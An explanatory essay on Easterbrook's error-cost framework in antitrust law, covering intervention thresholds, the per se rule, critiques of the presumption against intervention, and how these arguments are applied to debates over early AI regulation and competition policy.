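# Easterbrook's error-cost framework and the case against premature AI regulation

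## False positives, false negatives and the cost of each

The error-cost framework is a method for choosing legal rules when the people who apply them will sometimes get the facts wrong. A lawmaker who follows it picks the rule that minimises the total cost of wrongful intervention, wrongful inaction and running the legal system. Its best-known statement is Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), an article about US competition law. Writers on technology policy have since used the same kind of reasoning against early regulation of artificial intelligence, arguing that a bad rule may harm society more than a late one.

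In a typical antitrust case, a large manufacturer cuts its price by a third when a new competitor appears. The competitor fails within a year, and its owners sue. The price cut may have been predatory pricing, which means selling at a sacrifice to drive out a rival and recovering the loss through higher prices once the rival has gone. Or the manufacturer may have moved to the most profitable price now that customers can buy elsewhere, or it may have been promoting a new product. The judge must rule even though these explanations are hard to tell apart, as Kaplow (2018) shows in *Recoupment and Predatory Pricing Analysis*. To work out how much profit the firm gave up, a court has to estimate what prices, sales and costs would have been if the firm had priced differently.

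A false positive, or Type I error, is intervening against a practice or technology that is harmless or beneficial, as when a court punishes an honest price cut. A false negative, or Type II error, is failing to intervene against a harmful one, as when a court lets a predatory firm keep its monopoly.

| | The price cut is predatory | The price cut is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The court punishes it | Correct decision | False positive |
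| The court allows it | False negative | Correct decision |

Administrative cost, which arises in all four boxes, includes lawyers' and judges' time, evidence gathering, and firms' spending on compliance. Easterbrook wants to minimise the sum of three costs: those of anticompetitive practices that escape condemnation, of competitive practices that are "condemned or deterred", and of the system itself. On these terms, some harmful conduct is not worth pursuing, and Easterbrook notes that "we do not hold three-week trials about parking tickets".

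The words "or deterred" matter because a judgment also changes what other firms dare to do. Baker, in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis* (2015), imagines a city with draconian penalties for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody parks there, so there are no court cases, wrongful convictions or litigation costs. But a doctor who could have saved a life by stopping there drives on, and other drivers leave legal spaces near the hydrant empty for fear of an overzealous officer. If the city abolishes the rule instead, there are again no cases or wrongful convictions, but parked cars keep fire engines from reaching the water.

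Easterbrook mentions deterrence only as an effect of false positives. Manne's later restatement, in *Error Costs in Digital Markets* (2020), is more complete because it also counts how false negatives under-deter harmful conduct. More false positives do not always make people more careful. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, uses crime to explain why. Deterrence depends on the gap between the punishment an offender expects and the punishment an innocent person risks anyway, and convicting more innocent people narrows that gap, other things equal.

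### When to intervene

A simple rule follows from the two error costs. Let p be the probability, on the evidence available, that the conduct is harmful. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, and suppose for the moment that correct decisions cost nothing. Intervention is a mistake only if the conduct is benign, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of intervening is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the conduct alone is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_FN. Intervention is the cheaper course when

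p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and the court should act on whichever explanation is more likely. If a false positive costs three times as much as a false negative, the threshold is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, and a court that is 70% sure it has found predation should still rule for the firm. If a false negative costs 99 times as much as a false positive, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The same reasoning justifies clearing a building for a fire alarm that is nearly always false. In technology policy, a high threshold fits permissionless innovation, which lets people try new technologies without prior approval unless a compelling case shows serious harm. The precautionary principle, a family of principles that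 permit or require protective action before harm is scientifically certain, fits a low threshold.

Correct decisions can also be costly. If a justified intervention itself costs K, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN − K). With both errors at 100 and K at 20, it rises from 50% to about 56%. Gathering evidence is costly too. Suppose both errors cost 100, correct decisions are free again, and p is 30%. The court does best to leave the conduct alone, at an expected loss of 30, so even an investigation certain to settle the matter is worth no more than 30. Posner makes the same point when he says that nobody should spend a dollar on legal process to save 50 cents, or even 99, in error costs.

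The formula simplifies real cases. Kaplow objects to treating all false positives alike, since the harm from wrongly punishing a price cut depends on which innocent explanation is true. Also, the price cut is already in the past by the time of trial, so a finding of liability mainly changes how other firms behave afterwards. Kaplow therefore compares the harmful conduct that liability would deter with the useful conduct it would chill, and treats the probability of guilt as one part of that comparison. C_FP and C_FN have to include those effects on other firms for the threshold to be meaningful.

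Error-cost analysis is closely related to cost-benefit analysis. Given the same outcomes and probabilities, the two give the same answer, because measuring each outcome against the best available decision turns a sum of expected benefits into a sum of expected losses. They differ in emphasis. A cost-benefit study of a new rule can add up its predicted effects as if officials will always apply it correctly, while an error-cost analysis has to include how often officials make mistakes and how people who fear those mistakes behave.

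A burden of proof is narrower. It determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the accompanying standard of proof determines how sure the court must be. In ordinary US civil cases, the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Posner points out that this standard gives equal weight to a dollar wrongly taken from a defendant and a dollar wrongly denied to a plaintiff, which is the 50% case above. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a standard that deliberately favors acquittal.

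Error-cost reasoning can help lawmakers choose standards of proof and show when no such standard works well. Posner supposes a form of radiation that raises the risk of cancer by a tenth of one per cent. No one with cancer could show that the radiation probably caused it, so the emitter would pay nothing under the civil standard. If the emitter had to pay for every cancer among the people exposed, it would pay a thousand times the harm it did. Posner would let each sufferer recover a tenth of one per cent of the cost, which a choice between full liability and none rules out.

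### The per se rule and the Rule of Reason

US antitrust law forbids cartels and other agreements that suppress competition, along with certain mergers and certain ways of winning or keeping a monopoly. The government and private parties, including a defendant's competitors, can sue. The law is difficult for courts to apply because cooperation is common throughout business. Easterbrook observes that every partnership joins people who might otherwise be rivals.

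Courts separate good business conduct from bad in antitrust cases in two ways. Under the per se rule, they condemn a whole category of conduct without asking whether the particular instance did harm. The standard example is "naked" price fixing, in which rivals agree on a price without combining any of their production. Under the Rule of Reason, they examine case by case whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition, looking at its history, its purpose, and the state of the business before and after it was imposed.

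Choosing between the per se rule and the Rule of Reason can be difficult. Two American societies, ASCAP and BMI, sold blanket licences covering the work of almost all composers. The licences could be seen as price fixing by nearly every seller in the market, or as a way to spare music users thousands of separate negotiations. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule and called for the Rule of Reason.

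The per se rule rests on an error-cost argument that favours intervention. Courts accept that the rule will occasionally condemn a beneficial agreement, because such agreements are rare within the category and because trying every case on its merits would cost more and let more harmful agreements through. In the formula, p is so high for the category as a whole that a closer look at each case is not worth the cost.

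### The method before 1984

Posner set out the core of the method eleven years before Easterbrook's article. He saw the purpose of legal procedure as minimising the sum of "error costs" and the "direct costs" of running the courts, and he defined error cost as the probability of a mistake multiplied by its cost. He applied the method to questions such as whether someone facing deportation or the loss of a licence should get a trial-type hearing. The case for a hearing is strong when the stakes are high and the dispute depends on facts that a hearing would establish more accurately.

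Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, separated the two kinds of error. Their model, which Manne quotes, adds up the loss from activities that society wants to prevent, the loss from deterring desirable activities, and the cost of making and enforcing rules. These are essentially Easterbrook's three items, but Ehrlich and Posner used them to study the choice between precise rules and general standards.

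Antitrust scholars picked up the approach over the next five years, mostly for predatory pricing. In 1975 Phillip Areeda and Donald Turner proposed judging a price by whether it fell below a measure of the firm's costs. They did not name the framework, but according to the editors' introduction to *Classic Papers on Predatory Pricing*, their arguments translate readily into a comparison of false positives and false negatives. Horowitz (1977) took up the formal theory of decisions under uncertainty in *Decision Theory and Antitrust*. In 1979 Paul Joskow and Alvin Klevorick published *A Framework for Analyzing Predatory Pricing Policy*, which Baker credits with bringing the method into mainstream antitrust scholarship. They would choose the policy with the lowest combined expected cost of error and implementation, and they concluded that no single rule would be best in every market.

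Easterbrook presented his version of the framework in a lecture at the University of Texas on 4 April 1984, when he was a law professor at the University of Chicago, and the *Texas Law Review* published it that year. In a footnote, he lists Joskow and Klevorick among several authors who had proposed simplifying rules for single areas of antitrust, and says that he had borrowed from that work and was "generalizing it to all of antitrust". Priest (2010), in *The Limits Of Antitrust And The Chicago School Tradition*, also links the article to the older Chicago tradition of Aaron Director and Ronald Coase, who expected judges to err and thought markets better than governments at correcting monopoly.

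### The framework and the presumption

Easterbrook argued that when an antitrust court does not know whether a practice is harmful, it should prefer to err by excusing it. This presumption against intervention does not follow from the three-part sum, which would support the opposite presumption if excusing harmful practices cost more than condemning harmless ones.

Both sympathisers and critics distinguish the error-cost framework from the presumption against intervention. Truth on the Market's *'The Limits of Antitrust' by Frank Easterbrook*, an admiring summary, presents the cost sum and the preference for excusing doubtful practices as separate insights. Manne, who accepts the presumption, calls the greater cost of false positives a "further premise" and concedes that it is contested. *The Easterbrook Theorem*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, calls it the "Easterbrook assumption" and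 defends it on economic and empirical grounds. Baker argues that decision theory is a neutral tool that antitrust conservatives have skewed with mistaken assumptions about markets and courts.

Some writers use the name "error-cost framework" for both the weighing of error costs and the presumption that false positives cost more. Manne and Wright (2009), in *The Limits of Antitrust in the New Economy*, include that presumption in their definition of the framework. Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, calls the idea of weighing error costs well established but attributes the survival of the "error cost framework" mainly to lobbying by firms that profit from weak enforcement, a charge that can only be aimed at the presumption.

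Easterbrook's presumption against intervention depends on facts about how common harmful practices are, how much damage each kind of mistake does, and how long the damage lasts. Duration alone can change whether a court should intervene. Suppose wrongly condemning a practice costs society 20 a year for ten years, or 200 in all, and wrongly excusing one costs 30 in the first year. If new competitors halve the second harm every year, it totals about 60 over the decade, and the court should intervene only if the probability that the practice is harmful exceeds 200/260, or 77%. If the harm stays at 30 a year, it totals 300, and the threshold drops to 200/500, or 40%. A court that puts the probability at 60% should therefore intervene only if the harm persists.

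## Easterbrook's argument for tolerating doubtful business practices

Easterbrook's presumption against intervention rests on three premises, all of which critics dispute. He thought most cooperation between firms is beneficial, so a judge who excuses a doubtful practice will usually be right. He expected the harm from a wrongly excused practice to fade, but the loss from a wrongly condemned one to continue. He also thought society often loses more from banning an efficient practice than from tolerating a monopoly.

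### Most cooperation between firms is beneficial

Many ordinary contracts restrict someone's freedom to compete. A manufacturer may promise a dealer that no other shop in the city will carry its bicycles, and a restaurant chain may require franchisees to buy its sauce. Firms with no power over prices routinely use such terms, and would have little reason to unless the terms saved money or pleased customers. Easterbrook concluded that courts should not prohibit many good practices to stop a few bad ones. In *The Easterbrook Theorem*, Joshua Wright and Murat Mungan add that courts have a history of condemning contracts they do not understand. Their examples include exclusive territories and exclusive dealing, which courts treated harshly until economists could explain them better.

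Easterbrook illustrated the danger with tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also buy another. Suppose that 5 of every 100 tying arrangements are harmful, and that courts misjudge 10% of the harmful arrangements and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | 5 harmful arrangements | 95 beneficial arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Court condemns | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Court allows | 0.5 | 85.5 |

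Although the courts are right 90% of the time, about two-thirds of the arrangements they condemn are beneficial. Beneficial arrangements are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate leads the courts to condemn more beneficial arrangements than harmful ones.

The table counts errors, however, and says nothing about their cost. Compared with leaving all 100 arrangements alone, the courts prevent the harm from 4.5 and destroy the benefit of 9.5. Let H be the average harm prevented and B the average benefit lost. Leaving aside the cost of trials, condemnation pays when

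4.5 × H > 9.5 × B, or H / B > 2.1 (approximately).

If a bad arrangement does three times as much harm as a good one does good, the courts produce a net gain of 4B (13.5B − 9.5B). If the harm and the good are equal, the courts produce a net loss of 5B. A ban on all tying would be much harder to justify, since it would stop 95 good arrangements to prevent 5 bad ones. A bad arrangement would have to do more than 19 times as much harm as a good one does good.

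The example also assumes that courts see a random sample of tying arrangements. Baker objects that enforcers choose cases that show signs of harm. If half of the 100 arrangements that reach court are harmful, the same courts condemn 45 bad ones and only 5 good ones. Condemnation is then better on balance unless the average benefit of a good arrangement is more than nine times the average harm of a bad one.

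Easterbrook feared the opposite, that lawsuits disproportionately target good practices. A firm suffers when its competitor becomes more efficient, so it has a motive to sue over good practices. US law also awards successful private plaintiffs triple their losses, which, as Wright and Mungan point out, makes weaker claims worth filing. If only 2 of the 100 arrangements in court are harmful, courts condemn 1.8 bad ones and 9.8 good ones, and the break-even ratio rises to 5.4.

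Some evidence supports Easterbrook's fear. Baker cites a survey of cases that competitors filed in five federal districts between 1973 and 1983, which rated few of the claims about exclusionary practices, only a small minority, as meritorious. He replies that courts have since made such suits harder to bring, and that judges can discount a rival's bias as easily as a defendant's. Rivals are also often the first to notice a real violation.

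Even a ruling in a well-chosen case can deter good arrangements that were never in court. If lawyers respond to a ruling against one tying arrangement by advising against all similar ones, the harm extends to the 95 good arrangements in the economy. Baker's point about selection is therefore strongest when courts rule narrowly on the facts of each case.

It is also hard to establish how rare harmful arrangements are. Most studies of vertical restraints (terms that bind firms at different stages of supply, such as a manufacturer and its dealers) find benefits or no harm. But the data usually come from places where the law already forbids the harmful uses, so Baker argues that the low rate of harm may simply show that the law works.

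A better test compares places with different rules, as Alexander MacKay and David Smith did for resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer sets a minimum retail price. The Supreme Court lifted the federal per se ban on the practice in 2007, but some states kept their own. Across more than 1,000 categories of consumer goods, prices tended to be higher and sales lower in 15 states that had probably relaxed the rule than in nine that had probably kept it. MacKay and Smith did not systematically establish which manufacturers were setting retail prices, so their result is better evidence about the effects of the looser law than about those of the practice.

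Wright and Mungan are not persuaded by the deterrence argument. They say economists have looked for widespread harm from vertical restraints and struggled to find it. That is a fair reason to think most such restraints are harmless under current law, but it is weaker evidence of what firms would do if the law changed.

### Markets correct monopoly faster than courts correct precedents

Easterbrook argued that markets usually correct their mistakes sooner than courts do. A monopolist's high prices attract other firms into its market, and their competition brings prices down. A mistaken Supreme Court decision faces no such pressure and can bind firms in every industry until the Court or Congress changes it. Easterbrook conceded that entry can be slow and that the long run "may be a long time coming," and he saw the purpose of antitrust as speeding its arrival.

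Baker tests this claim by comparing how long cartels and bad precedents last. Easterbrook wrote that cartels "rarely last five years". Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow studied 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990, and found that the average cartel lasted more than eight years and the median seven. More than a quarter lasted at least a decade. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer if left to the market.

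The average in these figures may be too high, because cartels that collapse quickly may never come to light. Baker, however, cites later work that generally supports drawing conclusions from the cartels that authorities discover. The figures also concern price fixing, which Easterbrook was willing to condemn without a detailed inquiry. For dominant firms acting alone, the evidence is mostly a list of examples. Defenders of the presumption name General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox as near-monopolies that competition eventually wore down. Baker replies that such firms generally stayed dominant for decades.

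Bad precedents can last about as long as cartels. In *Schwinn* (1967), the Supreme Court banned certain limits on where and to whom dealers could resell a manufacturer's goods. The Court overruled the decision ten years later, after lower courts had looked for ways around it. *Appalachian Coals* (1933), which was too lenient in letting competing coal producers sell through a joint agency, lasted seven years.

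*Dr. Miles*, the 1911 decision that banned resale price maintenance, is a better example for Easterbrook, because the Court did not overrule it until 2007. But the ban was weaker than those dates suggest. In 1919 the Court allowed manufacturers to announce a retail price and stop supplying dealers who charged less, and from 1952 to 1975 federal law let states permit price agreements in some industries. If MacKay and Smith are right about the effects of lifting the ban, the ban may not have been a mistake.

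Wright and Mungan reply that an error's breadth matters as well as its duration. A bad precedent discourages a useful practice in many markets, while a wrongly excused merger usually harms one. When a defendant wins under the Rule of Reason, later plaintiffs can still sue other firms over the same practice. Wright and Mungan also find it ironic that critics say the law corrects its errors as quickly as markets do, yet complain that lenient Supreme Court rulings have survived for decades.

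The irony supports Easterbrook's view that precedents are slow to change but undermines his view that false negatives fade, because a lenient precedent can protect harmful conduct across a whole industry. For about a decade, until the Supreme Court intervened in 2013, lower courts largely protected "pay for delay" settlements, in which the maker of a branded drug pays a competitor to postpone a cheaper generic version. Baker reports a Federal Trade Commission estimate that these deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year.

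New competitors also can't correct a monopoly when the monopolist is able to keep them out. Microsoft protected its Windows operating system by shutting out the Netscape browser and the Java programming language, both of which threatened to make it easier for software to run on competing systems. Devlin and Jacobs observed in *Antitrust Error* in 2010 that Windows still had no effective challenger, years after the government won its case. They ask why the market alone should be expected to restore competition in every other case when the market and a court remedy together could not do so in this one.

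A dominant firm can also buy its future competitors, and it can often outbid smaller rivals for a promising start-up because it has monopoly profits to protect. The Federal Trade Commission accused the drug company Mallinckrodt of this after the only US seller of a hormone treatment for infantile spasms outbid other firms for the US rights to a competing drug. Mallinckrodt settled by paying $100 million and agreeing to license the competing drug. The hope of a buyout encourages people to found companies, so banning all such purchases would discourage some of them. But a court cannot rely on new firms to limit a monopolist's power if the monopolist is buying them.

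Hovenkamp argues that the economic theory behind this premise was already in decline when Easterbrook wrote. He traces it to work by George Stigler and Milton Friedman in the 1940s and 1950s, which favoured models in which competition nearly always prevails unless the government restrains it. By the 1980s, economists who studied industries were turning to models of imperfect competition, which they found easier to test and more useful for policy. Hovenkamp says Easterbrook was "writing defensively", and that later evidence suggests US merger policy went wrong in the mid-1980s. Wright and Mungan dispute the merger evidence, citing a critique of the methods John Kwoka used in an influential study. Hovenkamp's history makes it harder to present rapid self-correction as settled economics, though it does not show that the theory is wrong.

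### A banned efficiency costs more than a tolerated monopoly

Easterbrook thought that banning an efficient practice often does more harm than allowing a monopolistic one, even leaving aside how long each error lasts. The usual economic argument is that a monopoly causes a loss only on the sales it prevents, while an efficient practice saves money on every unit sold.

Suppose an industry makes 100 units a year at a cost of $10 each and sells them at that price. A cartel raises the price to $11, and customers buy only 90. The ten units no longer sold were worth between $10 and $11 to their buyers, an average of 50 cents more than they cost to make, so society loses about $5. Suppose instead that a court bans a practice that would have cut production costs by 5%, or 50 cents a unit. Over 100 units, society loses $50, ten times as much.

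This comparison leaves out the extra $90 that customers pay for the 90 units they still buy, because the cartel gains what they lose. Many antitrust scholars would count it, since they see consumer welfare as the main aim of the law. By that measure, the cartel costs consumers $95. Banning the cost-saving practice costs them about $50 if competition would have passed the whole saving on to them, so tolerating the cartel is the more expensive mistake.

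Devlin and Jacobs also doubt that society loses the full value of a banned practice, because firms will look for a substitute. Two firms that cannot merge may each expand instead and achieve similar savings, while customers benefit from the competition between them. In the example, if a substitute saves 40 cents a unit, the ban costs $10 a year instead of $50. Devlin and Jacobs add that the number of errors matters as well as the harm each one does. If courts wrongly excuse ten practices for every one they wrongly condemn, the false negatives could do more harm in total even if each does less.

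Wright and Mungan think the cost of false positives is especially high in digital markets. They cite estimates that Uber's basic service gave US consumers $6.76 billion in value beyond what they paid in 2015, and that search engines are worth about $17,500 a year to the median user. But these figures measure the value of whole products, and a ruling against one term in a search engine's contracts would risk only the part of that value that depends on the term.

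Truth on the Market's 2026 article *False Positives, Real Casualties* uses an airline merger to defend the principle that false positives do more harm than false negatives. In 2024 a US court blocked JetBlue from buying Spirit Airlines, a low-fare competitor, to preserve competition. Spirit then went bankrupt and left the market, so passengers lost the competitor anyway. This outcome counts against the merger's opponents, but the merger would also have ended Spirit as an independent airline. To call the ruling a false positive, we would need to know whether passengers would have had better fares and routes under JetBlue. Even then, one case could not show which kind of error does more harm on average.

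Some scholars keep Easterbrook's method but doubt his conclusion. Lambert calls the claim that false convictions are systematically worse than false acquittals "questionable". Devlin and Jacobs would set a different error rule for each kind of conduct. They would remain suspicious of private lawsuits but give more credit to cases brought by enforcement agencies, which have more expertise.

### The presumption in court

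To put his presumption into practice, Easterbrook proposed five filters that a case should pass before a full inquiry under the Rule of Reason. The court would first ask whether the defendant has market power, meaning that it can profitably raise prices, and then whether the practice could enrich the defendant by harming consumers. It would also ask whether firms in the industry use different methods of production and distribution, because competition can then show which works best. Fourth, it would check whether output had fallen, as it should if a monopoly is raising prices. Finally, it would ask whether the plaintiff is a competitor of the defendant, and treat the case with suspicion if so. Baker criticizes Easterbrook for applying the output test to the defendant's own sales, because a firm that drives out its rivals may sell more while the industry as a whole sells less.

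The Supreme Court has reasoned similarly about error costs. In *Matsushita* (1986), two US television makers accused 21 Japanese companies of charging high prices in Japan to fund below-cost sales in the United States. The Court thought such schemes implausible and made it harder for plaintiffs with weak evidence to reach trial. It warned that mistaken inferences "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect".

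The Court repeated that warning in *Trinko* (2004), a case about whether the telephone company Verizon had given competitors adequate access to its network. It weighed the "slight benefits" of antitrust intervention against the harm from false positives, and declined to expand a monopolist's duty to deal with its rivals. In *Credit Suisse* (2007), investors accused investment banks of colluding over the sale of newly issued shares. The Court left the matter to securities regulators, partly because it thought judges and juries across the country would be unusually likely to make mistakes.

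In a 2008 report, the Justice Department proposed acting against a dominant firm only if the harm from its conduct was substantially disproportionate to the benefit. The Federal Trade Commission objected, and the department withdrew the report in 2009, after a change of administration.

Wright and Mungan want to extend the presumption to the standard of proof. In their model, a court condemns a practice when the strength of the evidence passes a chosen threshold, and the best threshold minimizes expected error cost.

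Wright and Mungan compare that level with the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not". This can mean either that the evidence is more typical of harmful conduct than of beneficial conduct, or that the defendant has probably done harm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 defendants have done harm, and that a certain kind of document turns up three times as often in harmful cases as in beneficial ones. The document meets the standard on the first reading. It fails on the second, because the probability that a defendant with such a document has done harm is only 15/(15 + 95), or about 14%. They prove that the best standard is stricter than both readings if a false positive does more harm than a false negative and at least half of defendants are innocent.

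The proof assumes that false positives cost more than false negatives. Wright and Mungan defend that assumption separately and briefly, and acknowledge that direct evidence on the relative costs is scarce. Their model also holds firms' behaviour fixed, so it leaves out deterrence.

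## The case for waiting before regulating AI

Scholars who accept Easterbrook's presumption think it applies most strongly to innovation. In *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* (2010), Manne and Wright argued that novelty makes false positives both more likely and more harmful. Mistakes are more likely because economists, like courts, have tended to blame unfamiliar practices on monopoly until they understood them better. They also do more harm, as Manne explains, because punishing one innovation deters firms from attempting others.

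The harms of a new practice can be as hard to see as its benefits, so novelty may also make false negatives more likely. Manne distinguishes risk, where a court knows the odds, from ignorance, where it knows neither the odds nor the stakes, and he thinks antitrust courts usually work in ignorance. But a court that knows neither p nor the two error costs can't tell whether p exceeds the threshold. The case for restraint therefore has to rest on Manne and Wright's reading of history, which is that hostility to new practices mostly turned out to be mistaken.

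### AI competition policy

Manne founded the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that has applied this reasoning to AI. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told the US Justice Department that overenforcement could produce the concentration it was meant to prevent. The large technology companies are among the few firms able to challenge the leading AI developers, so keeping these companies out would protect those leaders. Manne and colleagues also doubted that having a lot of data guarantees success, since OpenAI's ChatGPT had beaten the chatbots of companies with far more data. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, adds that a data advantage matters for antitrust only if it durably keeps rivals out.

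*A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) compares today's regulators to the police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Its main example is Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft supplied money and computing power that a young company might not have found elsewhere. OpenAI stayed free to license its chatbot to Apple and later to buy computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave. Barnett argues that if regulators obstruct such deals, only the big platforms will be able to afford to build advanced models.

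He reports that in December 2025 OpenAI held 75% of the US chatbot market and Google's Gemini almost 6%. That is good evidence that Google's dominance in search did not carry over automatically to chatbots. It is weaker evidence that the new market will stay open, because OpenAI's 75% share could become hard to dislodge. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* cites continuing rivalry among at least eight companies as a reason to think the market has not tipped.

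Barnett supports some early intervention. He wants courts or legislators to strengthen copyright enforcement against AI developers because he thinks widespread infringement is the more likely market failure. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, sees the copyright suits as interest-group politics that mostly benefits large rights holders. Both men worry about false positives, but they disagree about which interventions are false positives.

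### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Outside competition policy, advocates of restraint usually argue for permissionless innovation. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, applied this argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay for the Technology Liberation Front. He would treat new technologies as innocent until proven guilty and deal with most harms afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He argues that people discover a technology's faults mainly by using it, so a rule that prevents experiments also prevents the learning that would make the technology safer.

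Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The weak version holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, takes this form and calls only for cost-effective measures. The strong version requires innovators to prove that a technology is safe before anyone may use it. In the threshold formula, the strong version sets the threshold close to zero, while the weak version only rules out a threshold close to 100%.

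Thierer criticizes the strong version. He accepts strict precaution for harms that are, for example, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he puts autonomous weapons in that category. Someone who holds the weak version could agree with him about most AI products. They would then disagree about which products are exceptions and how much evidence it takes to show that a product is one.

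### The argument for waiting

In comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, ICLE recommended "strategic forbearance" towards AI. Its argument has five premises:

1. Nobody yet knows how people will use AI or which uses will do harm.
2. Rules written now will be badly aimed, so they will block useful products and miss harmful ones.
3. Governments rarely correct such rules later.
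4. Existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety cover most harms in the meantime.
5. Waiting therefore has option value, because legislators keep the chance to write a better rule when they know more.

ICLE draws on Posner and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for the point about uncertainty. Ball reaches a similar conclusion from path dependence, the idea that early choices shape later ones and become hard to undo. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, or it might be a terrible idea, and Ball does not think we know enough to say which. A law that cripples it now could cause the concentration of power its drafters fear.

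Ball also gives the example of AI systems learning new skills on the job, which future systems will probably need to do. Developers might achieve this by letting a model consult a much longer record of what it has seen, which would require little change to regulation, or by having the model continually rewrite itself as it learns, which would create quite different risks. Ball doesn't want legislators to assume either outcome, but he does support early action against well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption.

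Ball also worries that a regulator set up for one purpose will end up serving another. He expects teachers, actors or therapists who feel threatened by AI to pressure an agency created to prevent catastrophes into protecting their jobs. Nevada and Illinois have already passed laws that, as he describes them, reserve mental health services for humans.

Ball applied the argument to two California bills. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have held large developers liable for catastrophic harms caused by their models. Ball opposed it, strongly at first and more moderately after late amendments, because he thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked its use of computing power to decide which models to cover. He supported SB 53 the next year, even though it kept a computing threshold. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes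 SB 53 as focused on transparency. Ball had said on the Lawfare podcast after the SB 1047 veto that transparency about safety plans was a good idea. So he supported SB 53 partly because it required less of developers.

The other part is new evidence. Within about a month of the final amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Ball concluded that superhuman coding and mathematics were in sight. He notes that no catastrophe occurred in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented. Waiting is supposed to work this way, with better evidence arriving before serious harm does. But the new law took about a year, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, objects that legislators who wait for clarity may act too late. Wiblin would rather pass rules early and revise them each year, since he doubts that AI will ever stop changing long enough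 for there to be a perfect time to legislate.

Ball says that being 60 or 70% confident in a picture of the future is not enough to impose a policy on millions of people. If we read this loosely as a 70% chance that a rule is needed, declining to act makes sense only if a mistaken rule would do at least 2.3 times (70/30) as much harm as mistaken inaction. Whether that ratio is reasonable depends largely on how much harm bad rules do and how long they last.

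### The measured cost of early rules

The best-studied example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and halved the entry of new ones. The paper's model of the market implies that the law cut consumers' long-run benefit from apps by about a third.

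Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, reply that Google itself removed many of the missing apps in a purge of outdated and low-quality ones. The number of apps in Google's store began to fall about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps from its store, had no comparable drop.

This reply seriously weakens the claim about apps that left but is less convincing about new apps. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%, which is hard to explain by a purge of clones and abandoned products. But Google was also changing how its store ranked apps, so the law may not have caused all of that fall. The estimated loss to consumers is probably too high for the same reason.

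Other research, cited by the newsletter Silicon Continent, finds that venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States after GDPR. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) finds that US investors also became less likely to lead funding rounds or to invest alone. This matters because lead investors help to evaluate young companies and organise their financing.

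To call GDPR a false positive, we would have to show that its losses were larger than its benefits. The law also made apps less intrusive, and Yun's (2024) review of the economic evidence weighs gains in privacy against possible losses of innovation and competition. GDPR is also a poor example of a premature rule, since it replaced a European directive from 1995. The studies are therefore better evidence of the harm from strict rules than of the harm from early ones.

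Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT provides a test closer to AI. The country's data protection authority imposed the block on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted it about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) first estimated that the output of Italian software developers fell by around 50% for two business days. They later replaced that paper with a larger study of over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and no longer found a large drop.

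In the new version of *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found no systematic change in experienced developers' overall output and a small fall in their routine work. Less experienced developers did more and better work. They were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with ChatGPT's mistakes.

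*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the productivity of Italian open-source developers fell 6.4% during the block and returned to normal afterwards. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked only at the first four working days, which may explain part of the difference. Neither result is strong evidence about the effects of a lasting ban, because developers could get around the block with a virtual private network and rival tools such as GitHub Copilot remained available.

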